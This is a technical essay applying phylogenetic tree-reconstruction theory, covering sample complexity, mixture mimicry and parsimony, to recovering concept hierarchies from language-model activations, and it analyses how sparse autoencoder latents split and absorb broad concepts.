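| Sparrow with trout, oak with daisy | 4 and 6 | 0.007 and 0.0006 | 46% |

The method would almost always separate birds from fish, but it would separate animals from plants only a little more often than a random guess, which is right a third of the time. Using two species each of bird, fish, tree and flower would raise the success rate for separating animals from plants to about 59%. With only four species, reaching 95% would take roughly 90,000 characters.

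This seems to contradict Nava and Wyart's result that the main directions of variation separate broad groups first, but their trees include the general words, such as "organism", "plant" and "animal". On the same fitted curve, removing those three words from their organism tree would reduce the eigenvalue of the broad split from 2.71 to 2.11, much closer to the 1.80 of the finer splits.

### Adding the words for general concepts

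Including words for general concepts, such as "bird" and "animal", reduces the need to infer branches from distant leaves. If every node has a word, no branch has to be inferred this way, and the correct tree is the spanning tree with the strongest links, which the Chow-Liu algorithm finds directly. On the fitted curve, the correlation is 0.29 between a parent and child and 0.085 between words two steps apart. With about 420 independent characters, the difference between these correlations would be three times its standard error.

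The tree can be recovered even if some of its nodes have no word. Choi and colleagues prove that if every hidden node is within a fixed number of steps of an observed one, recursive grouping needs only about log *n* samples for *n* observed items, even when branches are below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. By contrast, the number of samples neighbor joining needs on a long chain of hidden nodes grows faster than any power of *n*.

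The benefit depends on the word's vector lying close to the node it stands for. If "animal" has a correlation of only 0.3 with the point where the animal branches meet, it provides roughly as much information about that point as a word one step further down the tree.

### How many characters an activation contains

The theorems count independent characters, and the coordinates of an activation are correlated. For any method based on inner products or squared distances, an effective number of characters can be calculated from how much the vectors vary along each of their principal directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*, the random error is about the same as for

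$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

independent, equally variable characters. This number equals the width only if all the variances are equal. If they fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, 2,048 coordinates would be worth about 41 characters. The chance of separating the two birds from the two fish would then drop from 99.9% to about 54%, and the chance of separating animals from plants would drop to 35%.

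Rotating the axes doesn't change this number, so the arbitrary choice of axes doesn't affect distance methods. For methods that treat each coordinate as a trait, a rotation mixes the traits and can change which tree they support. Whitening raises the effective number by making the variances equal, though it can also shrink the directions that contain the taxonomy. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated but can still depend on one another.

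Averaging over more prompts removes the part of each vector that varies with context but doesn't add characters, just as sequencing a gene again removes reading errors without revealing another gene. If a researcher instead treats each prompt as a character, as the information distance allows, more prompts add information only if they differ enough to count as separate draws.

Dependence between characters weakens the guarantees, but some limits still hold. One is an upper bound, described by Mossel and Steel, on the chance of resolving a deep split. In their example, four groups of 100 species have been separate for at least a billion years, and each DNA site changes about once every 50 million years. Any method would need at least 700 million sites to have much more than a 50% chance of working out how the groups are related. For the fitted curve, the same bound implies that each extra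 level of a binary tree requires at least 1.7 times as many characters, however the coordinates depend on one another.

Coordinates may not even be random samples. In the idealised form of Nava and Wyart's theory, the inner products of the word vectors equal the co-occurrence table exactly. More coordinates would add finer detail to the vectors without reducing any random error. Mistakes would come from associations between particular words, and a wider model would not correct them. On the fitted curve, the total similarity of the true pairs is 0.33 for the birds and fish, compared with 0.03 for either wrong pairing. If penguin and trout appeared together about 38% more often than chance, the total for their pairing would equal that of the true one. For animals and plants the margin is much smaller, and sparrow and oak would only need to appear together 3% more often than chance.

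### Attributes that follow different trees

The theorems also assume that all characters follow one tree with one set of branch lengths. But some coordinates may reflect taxonomy while others reflect habitat, size or how people use an animal. *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree can mimic another topology* (Matsen and Steel, 2007) proves that characters from one topology with two sets of branch lengths can have exactly the same combined distribution as characters from a different tree, so even unlimited data can be misleading.

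The next table gives an example built from their equations. All the characters follow the tree that pairs penguin with sparrow and eel with trout, but 88% have one set of correlations and 12% have another. The last column describes a single tree that pairs penguin with eel and sparrow with trout. With unrounded values, this tree predicts exactly the same data.

| Branch | θ for 88% of characters | θ for 12% of characters | θ on the wrong tree |
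|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Sparrow | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Eel | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Trout | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The penguin, eel and trout branches are longer for the smaller set of characters, and the sparrow branch is shorter. Matsen and Steel show that exact mimicry requires this kind of pattern, along with a short middle branch in at least one set. The wrong tree fits perfectly here, so there is no poor fit to reveal the error, as there often is with a wrong model. Standard criteria for comparing models would even rank it higher, because it needs one set of branch lengths instead of two.

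A mixture can mimic a different tree exactly only at precise parameter values, but it can do so approximately over a range of values. Matsen and Steel prove that the mixtures for which maximum likelihood gives the wrong single tree fill a region with as many dimensions as the model has parameters, so a small change in the values doesn't remove the problem. Štefankovič and Vigoda (2006), in *Phylogeny of Mixture Models*, construct equal mixtures of two sets of branch lengths for which maximum likelihood gives the wrong tree. Some of their examples use the Jukes–Cantor model, which has four states and makes all changes equally likely. They also prove that mixtures in this model always identify the true topology, so a researcher who fits a single tree can get the wrong answer even when the right one could be recovered from the data.

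Having more states makes mimicry harder. Matsen and Steel cite Allman and Rhodes's result that the topology is identifiable for almost all parameter values if there are more states than sets of branch lengths. *When Do Phylogenetic Mixture Models Mimic Other Phylogenetic Models?* (2012) adds that with four states, a mixture of two or three sets on one topology cannot match a single tree with a different topology unless some branches have zero length. SAE latents treated as on or off have only two states, which gives the least protection against mimicry.

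*Mixed-up trees* (2007), by Matsen, Mossel and Steel, proves that, for two-state characters, a mixture of two sets of branch lengths can mimic only trees one nearest-neighbour interchange away from the true tree. Such an interchange swaps two groups, such as sparrow and eel, across a single internal branch. A taxonomy could therefore have one misplaced group but otherwise be correct.

Squared distances avoid this form of mimicry if each concept is its parent plus a perpendicular refinement. The total squared distance is the sum of the squared distances within each group of coordinates. If each group's distances are additive on the same topology, so is the total, even if the branch lengths differ between groups. The logarithmic distance lacks this guarantee, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

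If groups of coordinates follow different topologies, squared distances can still give the wrong tree, but they show signs of the conflict. In the earlier example, where a shared aquatic component could pair penguin with dolphin, the two largest sums were unequal, which cannot happen on a single tree.

If researchers know which characters belong together, they can build a tree from each set and take a majority vote. Matsen and Steel show that this finds the true tree as the number of independent sets grows, if each set favours the true tree over every alternative by some minimum factor. For a language model, the sets could come from different layers or kinds of prompt, but these would share much of their error because they come from the same network.

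### Concepts with two parents

Gu (2025) explains in *Unfolding Tensors to Identify the Graph in Discrete Latent Bipartite Graphical Models* that tests on sets of four items work because a tree has only one path between any two nodes. A hierarchy that places dog under both canine and domestic animal can have more than one. Gu studies networks with one layer of hidden categories, in which an observed item can have several parents. The connections in these networks are identifiable if each hidden category has at least two "pure" children, meaning observed items with no other parent.

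Biological groups could meet this condition, since penguin and albatross are birds and not domestic animals, but the category of domestic animals could not, because every domestic animal also belongs to a biological group. Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, give a weaker condition for hierarchies with several layers of on–off categories. If each category has at least three children, pure or not, the structure is identifiable for almost all parameter values. The category of domestic animals could meet this weaker condition, but the proof assumes the number of categories in each layer is known.

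When the data can't support a complete hierarchy, a researcher can aim for part of one. *Distorted metrics on trees and phylogenetic forests* considers reconstructing a large portion of the tree. For concepts, this could mean reporting birds and fish as separate groups without claiming to know how they join, or adding the word "animal" to help connect them.

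## How sparse dictionaries split and absorb broad concepts

A "bird" latent that fired on every bird and nothing else would be an ideal trait for reconstructing a tree. But SAE training penalises latent activity, and representing a penguin with a "penguin" latent alone incurs a smaller penalty than also activating a "bird" latent. Broad latents therefore tend to disappear or fail to fire on some examples of their concept, even when the activations represent that concept very simply.

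### Splitting in wider dictionaries

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) recounts an example of splitting from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one replaced this broad latent with separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64, instead of keeping it and adding the narrower ones below it.

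In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a simpler case from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier on the most useful latent, then add more latents one at a time. They count an added latent as part of a split if it raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08. Splits were more common in SAEs that use fewer latents at a time. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter.

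Dorrell shows that splitting can continue until each direction in the data has its own latent. Suppose an activation uses two perpendicular latents, each with strength 1. A single latent pointing straight at the activation could reproduce it with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, which would lower the penalty from 2 to 1.41. If latents are unlimited, the penalty can be lowered in the same way for every activation that uses two latents with different directions. In practice, extra latents stop helping once the reconstruction error of every activation is small enough relative to the penalty.

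Splitting is therefore weak evidence that a model has the corresponding subcategories. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, neither of which had subgroups. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

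### How absorption lowers the penalty

In absorption, the broad latent survives but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the penalty in a small example, which can be restated with birds. Let **b** and **p** be perpendicular unit vectors. A typical bird has the activation **b**, and a penguin has **b** + **p**, so the penguin component **p** never occurs without the bird component **b**.

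The SAE has a bird latent and a penguin latent. Each has a direction **d** and an encoder vector **e**, whose inner product with the activation gives the latent's strength. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$\mathbf e_1=\mathbf b-\delta\,\mathbf p,\qquad \mathbf e_2=\mathbf p,\qquad \mathbf d_1=\mathbf b,\qquad \mathbf d_2=\mathbf p+\delta\,\mathbf b.$$

| Activation | Bird latent | Penguin latent | Reconstruction | Penalty |
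|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird, **b** | 1 | 0 | **b** | 1 |
| Penguin, **b** + **p** | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)**b** + **p** + δ**b** = **b** + **p** | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty for a penguin falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, the bird latent no longer fires on penguins, and the penguin latent's direction contains the whole bird component.

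This proof lets the penguin latent's direction grow longer, but Bricken and colleagues fix every direction at length 1. The penguin latent then needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This penalty still falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the restriction weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

As Shi and colleagues note, the proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't establish that training will end in absorption. Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only together with another.

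Absorption can also be partial. In one experiment where the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. An SAE that activates a fixed number of latents, instead of penalizing their strength, also absorbed the parent, because turning one latent off lets another turn on.

### The latent that misses "short"

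Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in language models because its correct answers are unambiguous. They gave a model examples of words and their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the letter from the activation at the new word.

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which a probe for the same feature classified correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

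The team then switched latent 1085 off. The model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, fell by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" latent that represents the first letter.

To measure how often this happens, the team finds all the latents that a letter has split into. It then collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents, and estimates the effect of switching off each of the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that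 are absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs, mostly published ones for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, along with some they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every one. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active at once. Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 35%. Training a larger SAE therefore doesn't solve the problem, and using a smaller or less sparse one only reduces it.

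The rates could be too low or too high. The test misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed component or the main latent fires weakly. Shi and colleagues point out that the team set its thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the test gives false positives. The test also covers only spelling, where the nesting is perfect because every token "short" starts with S. Taxonomic concepts nest less strictly, since a text can discuss penguins in ways that have little to do with their being birds.

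### Why strictly nested latents are unstable

Dorrell proves more generally that a dictionary isn't optimal for the training objective if one latent fires only when another is active, unless the two latents have the same direction.

A small adjustment shows why. Suppose a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. Move a small amount ε of the dog direction into the labrador latent, and reduce the dog latent's strength on labradors to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same. If the labrador latent's strength is *z* and the cosine similarity between the two directions is *c*, the penalty on a labrador changes by approximately

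$$-\varepsilon\,(1-c)\,z,$$

which is a saving for any *c* below 1. The adjustment stops being possible once the dog latent has reached zero on some labrador, because strengths can't be negative. By then the labrador latent no longer fires only when the dog latent does. The result therefore rules out strict nesting but doesn't determine how many labradors the dog latent will miss.

Mutually exclusive latents, such as "mammal" and "fish", can be stable. Dorrell therefore treats splitting and absorption as two ways of reaching the same arrangement. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but means "a dog not covered by any breed latent".

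The dog latent is also impure when the dictionary has no labrador latent. Because every labrador is a dog, an optimal dictionary mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model.

Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the condition on text like the training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" did. A researcher could mistake this pattern for a hierarchy, but it appears only because the text is unlike the SAE's training data. The theory assumes an idealised SAE with no restrictions on its encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

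### When a family collapses into its parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean that a whole family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapses into one shared direction for fruit, and the SAE loses the distinctions between them. Chanin uses the term for a different outcome, in which a specific latent takes over the content of a general one.

Their theory gives each child concept the vector **v** + α**r**ᵢ. Here **v** is the parent direction, **r**ᵢ is a refinement specific to the child, and α is the size of the refinement. All the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. If *k* children are present at once, the activation is *k***v** plus α times the sum of their refinements. The SAE pays λ for each active latent, whatever its strength, and could encode the activation in two ways:

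| Encoding | Reconstruction error | Cost of active latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | 0 | λ*k* | λ*k* |
| Only the parent latent | α²*k* | λ | α²*k* + λ |

The totals are equal at

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Above this value, using the parent latent alone gives a lower loss. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten, so families collapse more easily when many members appear together. When only one child is present, as in an activation that represents a single animal, the theory predicts no collapse at any value of λ, because both encodings use one latent and only the child's latent reconstructs the activation exactly.

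Each child latent in this theory contains the parent direction, just as the "short" latent contains the S direction, so the encoding on the other side of Zhang's boundary resembles absorption in Chanin's sense. Zhang and colleagues also consider an encoding that combines the parent latent with separate latents for the refinements. This encoding is the closest to a human taxonomy, but their formulas imply that it is never optimal.

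The team checked the boundary on 30 combinations of family size and α, and the predicted value was within 5.3% of the observed one in every case. This check compared the two costs on simulated activations and did not test trained SAEs, so close agreement was likely. The team also trained SAEs for 16 combinations, and in 12 of them the change came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting.

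The results on a real language model, Pythia-160m, are harder to interpret. The team preregistered a test based on the share of a WordNet family's members that most strongly activate the same latent. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the estimated boundary, but found +0.41. Much of this correlation came from family size, because one latent is more likely to be the strongest for a large share of members by chance when the family is small.

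The team then developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. After controlling for family size, this measure correlated with the estimated boundary at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 on families not used to develop the measure, and they did not appear in randomly assembled families. The measure seems to detect something about real categories, but the team chose it after the first test failed and used a different version for each layer. The published SAEs they studied also use a fixed number of latents and have no λ, so the results can't confirm where the boundary lies.

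### Penalising latents across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute both splitting and absorption to SAEs measuring sparsity one activation at a time. The usual objective does not discourage an SAE from representing the bird component with the bird latent when the input is a sparrow and with the penguin latent when the input is a penguin.

Their remedy adds a penalty that depends on a batch of activations. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared strengths over the batch, then add the same quantity for the latent with the most similar direction. They multiply this total by the squared cosine similarity between the two directions, so latents with perpendicular directions incur no extra penalty.

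An example with 20 typical birds and five penguins shows how this changes the incentive. The activations are the same as in the earlier derivation, all directions have length 1, and the cosine weight is left out:

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Penalty across the batch | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

Full absorption lowers the usual penalty but raises the batch penalty. However, the batch penalty is lowest, at 7.07, when the penguin latent absorbs a third of the bird component. In general, the batch penalty discourages absorption only above a certain level, which depends on how often the parent occurs without the child. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs were above that level, which is about 10% of the parent component for a typical pair in their data. The cosine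 weight separately pushes directions towards being perpendicular, which can reduce absorption further.

They tested the method with the first-letter task and compared it with several others. Batch TopK, the baseline, limits the average number of active latents. OrtSAE penalises latents with similar directions, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. These are the most recent absorption rates:

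| Model and layer | Batch TopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

C²R reduces absorption by about two thirds or more in every row. The paper describes C²R's rates on the two 8B models as the lowest, but Matryoshka's is lower on Llama 3 8B. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, but the difference is small. On a score where 1 means the SAE leaves the model's output unchanged, C²R reached 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and they tied at 0.973 on layer 20.

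It is unclear why the rates for Qwen3 8B, the newest of these models, are so much lower. The SAE may absorb less, or the test may detect less of the absorption. The rates are also not directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues, whose original test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Training the baseline on twice as much text did not help, and its rate on layer 12 was 21.5%.

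The evidence on splitting is weaker because the first-letter task produces few splits. On layer 12, the average number of latents per letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04, a difference of one or two letters out of 26. On Qwen3 8B, it did not change. Jin and colleagues also warn that the method may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. This could affect concepts for related animals, since their vectors share a component.

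### Could an absorbed dictionary be right?

The discussion so far treats a bird latent that misses penguins as an error. Shi and colleagues question whether latents that merge correlated features are errors too. The model itself may merge those features, and a dictionary that does the same would then describe the model correctly while disagreeing with a human list of concepts.

The argument also applies to absorption. If the penguin component never occurs without the bird component, the activations **b** and **b** + **p** can be described exactly either by a bird latent and a penguin refinement or by separate latents for typical birds and penguins. More data of the same kind would not favor either description. We prefer the first because we know that penguins are birds. Bricken and colleagues likewise left open whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

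The experiment on "short" provides some evidence against this reading. The model's answer depended on the same S direction that the probe uses for other words. If the model had stored "short" as an unrelated unit, removing that direction should have made little difference. Here, the model seems to represent the general property consistently, and the gap comes from the SAE. For taxonomic concepts, the closest evidence is Park and colleagues' result for held-out words, but it concerns unembeddings. A direct test would remove from a penguin's activation the component that other birds share, then check whether the model still treats the penguin as a bird.

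## Parsimony with dictionary latents as characters

Parsimony starts from a table of which taxa have which traits. If SAE latents serve as the traits, the table has a row for each concept and a column for each latent, with a 1 where the latent fires on the concept and a 0 where it doesn't. The tables in this section are invented. A dictionary with clean latents for "animal", "bird" and "fish" would give:

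| | animal | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **sparrow** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **owl** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **trout** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **salmon** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **oak** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With real data, researchers would have to decide what counts as firing, because a latent may fire on "owl" in some prompts but not in others. The likely mistakes depend on the dictionary. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse SAEs tended to learn latents that rarely fired wrongly but missed many examples, while less sparse SAEs had the opposite problem. A cutoff above zero can add more misses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports that in SAEs for image models, a general latent tends to fire more weakly when a specific one fires strongly, so a cutoff could change the general latent's entry from 1 to 0.

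### When the latents fit one tree exactly

Each latent fires on a set of concepts. A perfect phylogeny is a rooted tree on which every latent switches on exactly once and never switches off. Jansson (2016), in *Directed Perfect Phylogeny (Binary Characters)*, states that such a tree exists if and only if any two latents' sets of concepts are either disjoint or nested. In the table, the bird and fish sets are disjoint, and both lie inside the animal set.

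We build the tree by placing each set inside the smallest other set that contains it. This puts the birds and the fish in separate groups within the animals, with oak outside. Scotland and Steel note in *Circumstances in which parsimony but not compatibility will be provably misleading* (2014) that only one tree fits such characters without adding branches the characters don't support.

*Persistent Phylogeny* (2015) states the same condition as a test on pairs of columns. Two latents conflict if one concept has only the first, another has only the second, and a third has both. "Bird" and "lives in water" would conflict, because sparrow has only the first, trout has only the second, and penguin has both.

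Real tables would rarely pass this test. If an "animal" latent missed each of 26 animals independently at the 19.1% rate that Jin and colleagues' baseline SAE had on first letters, it would fire on all 26 only 0.4% of the time. At the Matryoshka SAE's 3.6% rate, it would fire on all 26 about 39% of the time.

### Counting changes with Fitch's algorithm

When no tree fits perfectly, parsimony lets latents change more than once and selects the tree with the fewest changes in total. Walter Fitch published the standard counting method in 1971, and the textbook chapter *Parsimony methods* describes it step by step. For one latent on one candidate tree, it works as follows:

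1. Give each leaf a set containing its observed state, {0} or {1}.
2. Move from the leaves towards the root. At each node, take the states that the two sets below it have in common.
3. If they have none in common, combine the two sets instead and count one change.

For the "bird" latent on the true tree, the node above sparrow and owl gets {1}, and the node above trout and salmon gets {0}. These sets don't overlap, so the node above them gets {0, 1} and the algorithm counts one change. Oak's {0} overlaps with {0, 1}, so the algorithm doesn't count another. "Animal" and "fish" also need one change each, so the true tree's score is 3.

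The score doesn't depend on where we put the root, so this method produces an unrooted tree. Oak is the only concept without the "animal" latent, so one change on oak's branch explains that column on any unrooted tree. The latent can show that oak lies outside the other four concepts, but it can't help to group those four.

### Searching for the best tree

Scoring one tree is fast because the work grows in proportion to the number of taxa, but finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. Graham and Foulds (1982), in *Unlikelihood That Minimal Phylogenies for a Realistic Biological Study Can Be Constructed*, proved that finding the most parsimonious tree is NP-complete even when characters have only two states. A fast method guaranteed to find the best tree would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. They recommended heuristics,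 which run quickly but may miss the best tree.

For a small taxonomy, an exact search is still practical. *Returning to the roots*, a study of extinct amphibians, used branch and bound for up to 30 taxa. This method builds trees step by step and abandons a partial tree once it can't beat the best complete one found so far. The 26 animals in Deng and colleagues' experiment would fall within that range.

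For larger data sets, the amphibian study started from 10,000 trees, each built by adding the taxa in a random order, and improved them by tree bisection and reconnection, which cuts a tree in two and rejoins the pieces at different branches. Such searches can get stuck on a tree that no single rearrangement improves. *Using tree diversity to compare phylogenetic heuristics* describes one remedy, the parsimony ratchet. It gives extra weight to between 5% and 25% of the characters, searches until it reaches a different tree, and then resumes from that tree with the original weights. *Pandemic-scale phylogenetics* found that the fastest approach for its coronavirus trees was to split the tree into parts, improve each part separately and merge them again.

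### How absorption moves the owl

Suppose the dictionary also has an "owl" latent that has absorbed the animal component, so "animal" no longer fires on owl. We can leave the owl latent itself out of the count, because it fires on one concept and adds one change to every tree. The next table compares the true tree with a false one that places owl beside oak and keeps trout with salmon:

| Latent | Fires on | Changes on true tree | Changes with owl beside oak |
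|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Sparrow, trout, salmon | 2 | 1 |
| Bird | Sparrow, owl | 1 | 2 |
| Fish | Trout, salmon | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **4** |
| **Total with a second animal latent that also misses owl** | | **6** | **5** |

With one such gap, these two trees tie for the best score among the 15 possible trees. A wide dictionary might contain a second latent for animals in general. If that latent also misses owl, the false tree scores better because it needs only 5 changes, compared with 6 for the true tree.

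In general, moving oak next to owl removes one change for every animal-wide latent that fails to fire on owl and adds one for every narrower latent that fires on owl and at least one other animal. The false tree therefore needs fewer changes than the true one whenever latents of the first kind outnumber those of the second. Gaps are less harmful when they fall on different animals, such as owl for one animal-wide latent and trout for another, because they then support different wrong trees.

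Gaps may coincide, since an owl latent that contains everything animals have in common makes every animal-wide latent unnecessary for owl. But no one appears to have measured how often latents for taxonomic categories miss the same concept.

The owl latent could also absorb the bird component, which seems at least as likely, since every owl is a bird. "Bird" would then fire only on sparrow and provide no evidence about grouping. With just one animal latent, the false tree would need 3 changes and the true tree 4, so parsimony would favor the false tree. The extra absorption would also remove the conflict between "animal" and "bird", which was the only sign of the first gap. The sets would again be nested or disjoint, so the table would pass the perfect-phylogeny test and give a tree on which owl isn't an animal.

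Absorption across a whole group has a milder effect. If the bird latent takes over the animal component on every bird, "animal" fires only on trout and salmon, and parsimony still recovers the correct tree of five concepts. If the table also included dog and cat, "animal" would fire on the fish and the mammals but not on the birds. Parsimony would then group fish with mammals, even if no other latent supported that group.

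### Long-branch attraction

More data doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, proved this for four species and two-state characters. With the earlier animals as the four species, the true tree pairs penguin with sparrow and eel with trout. Each character flips with probability *P* on the long branches to penguin and eel, and *Q* on the other three branches, including the middle one. Both probabilities are below one half, and flips are equally likely in either direction.

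Only characters that divide the four taxa two against two affect the choice of tree. Parsimony selects the pairing that the largest number of these characters support. As characters accumulate, their proportions approach their probabilities, so the method converges on the true tree only if the true pairing is the most probable one. Felsenstein showed that this requires

$$P^2<Q(1-Q).$$

If *Q* is 0.1, the limit for *P* is 0.3. With *P* at 0.4, Felsenstein's formulas give these probabilities:

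| Pairing that a character supports | Probability |
|---|---|
| Penguin with sparrow, eel with trout (true) | 6.8% |
| Penguin with eel, sparrow with trout | 12.4% |
| Penguin with trout, sparrow with eel | 5.2% |

The true pairing gets more support than pairing penguin with eel about 8% of the time with 100 characters, and almost never with 1,000. Characters change so often on the two long branches that both reach the same state by chance more often than a single change on the short middle branch marks the true groups. Biologists call this long-branch attraction.

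Whether the condition is met depends on how unequal the branches are. If all five flip probabilities are equal and below one half, parsimony converges on the right tree. If the other branches have the 35% flip probability implied by Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, parsimony fails only when the penguin and eel branches have flip probabilities above about 48%, which is close to chance. In that model, the average spacing of concepts isn't a problem for parsimony with four taxa, but very atypical concepts could be.

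Absorption can make parsimony inconsistent in the same way, although Felsenstein's proof doesn't cover it and no one appears to have published the argument. Suppose a researcher draws latents at random from a large pool in which 10% are animal-wide latents that miss owl and 5% are bird latents that fire on both sparrow and owl. With 100 latents, the false tree beats the true one about 88% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. Owl and oak share zeros for different reasons, much as penguin and eel share states that they acquired separately. But a single owl latent can cause all of the gaps, whereas Felsenstein's characters change independently.

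Fitch acknowledged the problem in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note on his algorithm, and called telling the good cases from the bad ones an open question. Testing a method on a few concepts may not answer it. *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent* (2024) examines data from many genes whose trees can differ from the species tree. With such data, parsimony converges on the right rooted tree for four species but can fail for five or more.

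### What splitting removes

Splitting removes evidence rather than creating false evidence. Suppose separate "sparrow" and "owl" latents replace "bird". Each fires on only one concept, so each requires one change on every possible tree. The table now has four columns instead of three, but only "fish" still helps group the concepts. Three trees tie for the best score, pairing sparrow with owl, sparrow with oak, or owl with oak.

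A latent can affect the choice of tree only if it fires on at least two concepts and fails to fire on at least two others. A wider dictionary can therefore have many more latents but fewer useful ones. If a broad latent splits into narrower ones, such as one for owls and one for songbirds, these would still provide evidence for those groups if the table included several species of each, but they would not show that owls and songbirds belong together. Deep branches are most at risk because they depend on broad latents.

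If every latent fitted the tree perfectly, a fully resolved tree of 26 concepts would need a separate latent for each of its 23 internal branches. Fewer can be enough if some fit imperfectly. *On the number of binary characters needed to recover a phylogeny* (2011) proves that parsimony can recover any tree of *N* taxa from a number of two-state characters proportional to log *N*, because characters that change more than once on the tree can still be informative. Latents that group concepts in conflicting ways are therefore not always harmful. But the proof uses characters designed for a particular tree, and SAE training does not choose latents to recover a tree.

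### Making losses cheaper

Dollo parsimony might seem better suited to latents because it allows repeated losses, and absorption turns ones into zeros. Each character can appear only once but can disappear any number of times, and the best tree has the fewest disappearances. The method needs a known starting state. Using oak as the outgroup provides one, with every latent off.

On the true tree, "animal" appears at the ancestor of all four animals and is lost on the branch to owl. "Bird" and "fish" are never lost, so the total is one loss. On the false tree, owl branches off first, then sparrow, then trout and salmon. "Animal" appears after owl has branched off and is never lost. "Bird" appears at the ancestor of all four animals and is lost once, on the branch to the fish. The total is again one loss, so Dollo parsimony does not break the tie. If a second animal latent also misses owl, the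 true tree requires two losses and the false tree only one, so Dollo parsimony favors the false tree.

Less extreme weights don't break the tie either. David Sankoff's algorithm, which *Parsimony methods* also covers, lets researchers give different changes different weights. Suppose switching a latent on has a weight of 1 and switching it off (a loss) has a weight of 0.2. The "animal" latent then scores 1.2 on the true tree and 1 on the false one, while "bird" scores 1 on the true tree and 1.2 on the false one, so both trees total 2.2. The trees stay tied for any loss weight up to 1, because each needs exactly one loss that the other avoids.

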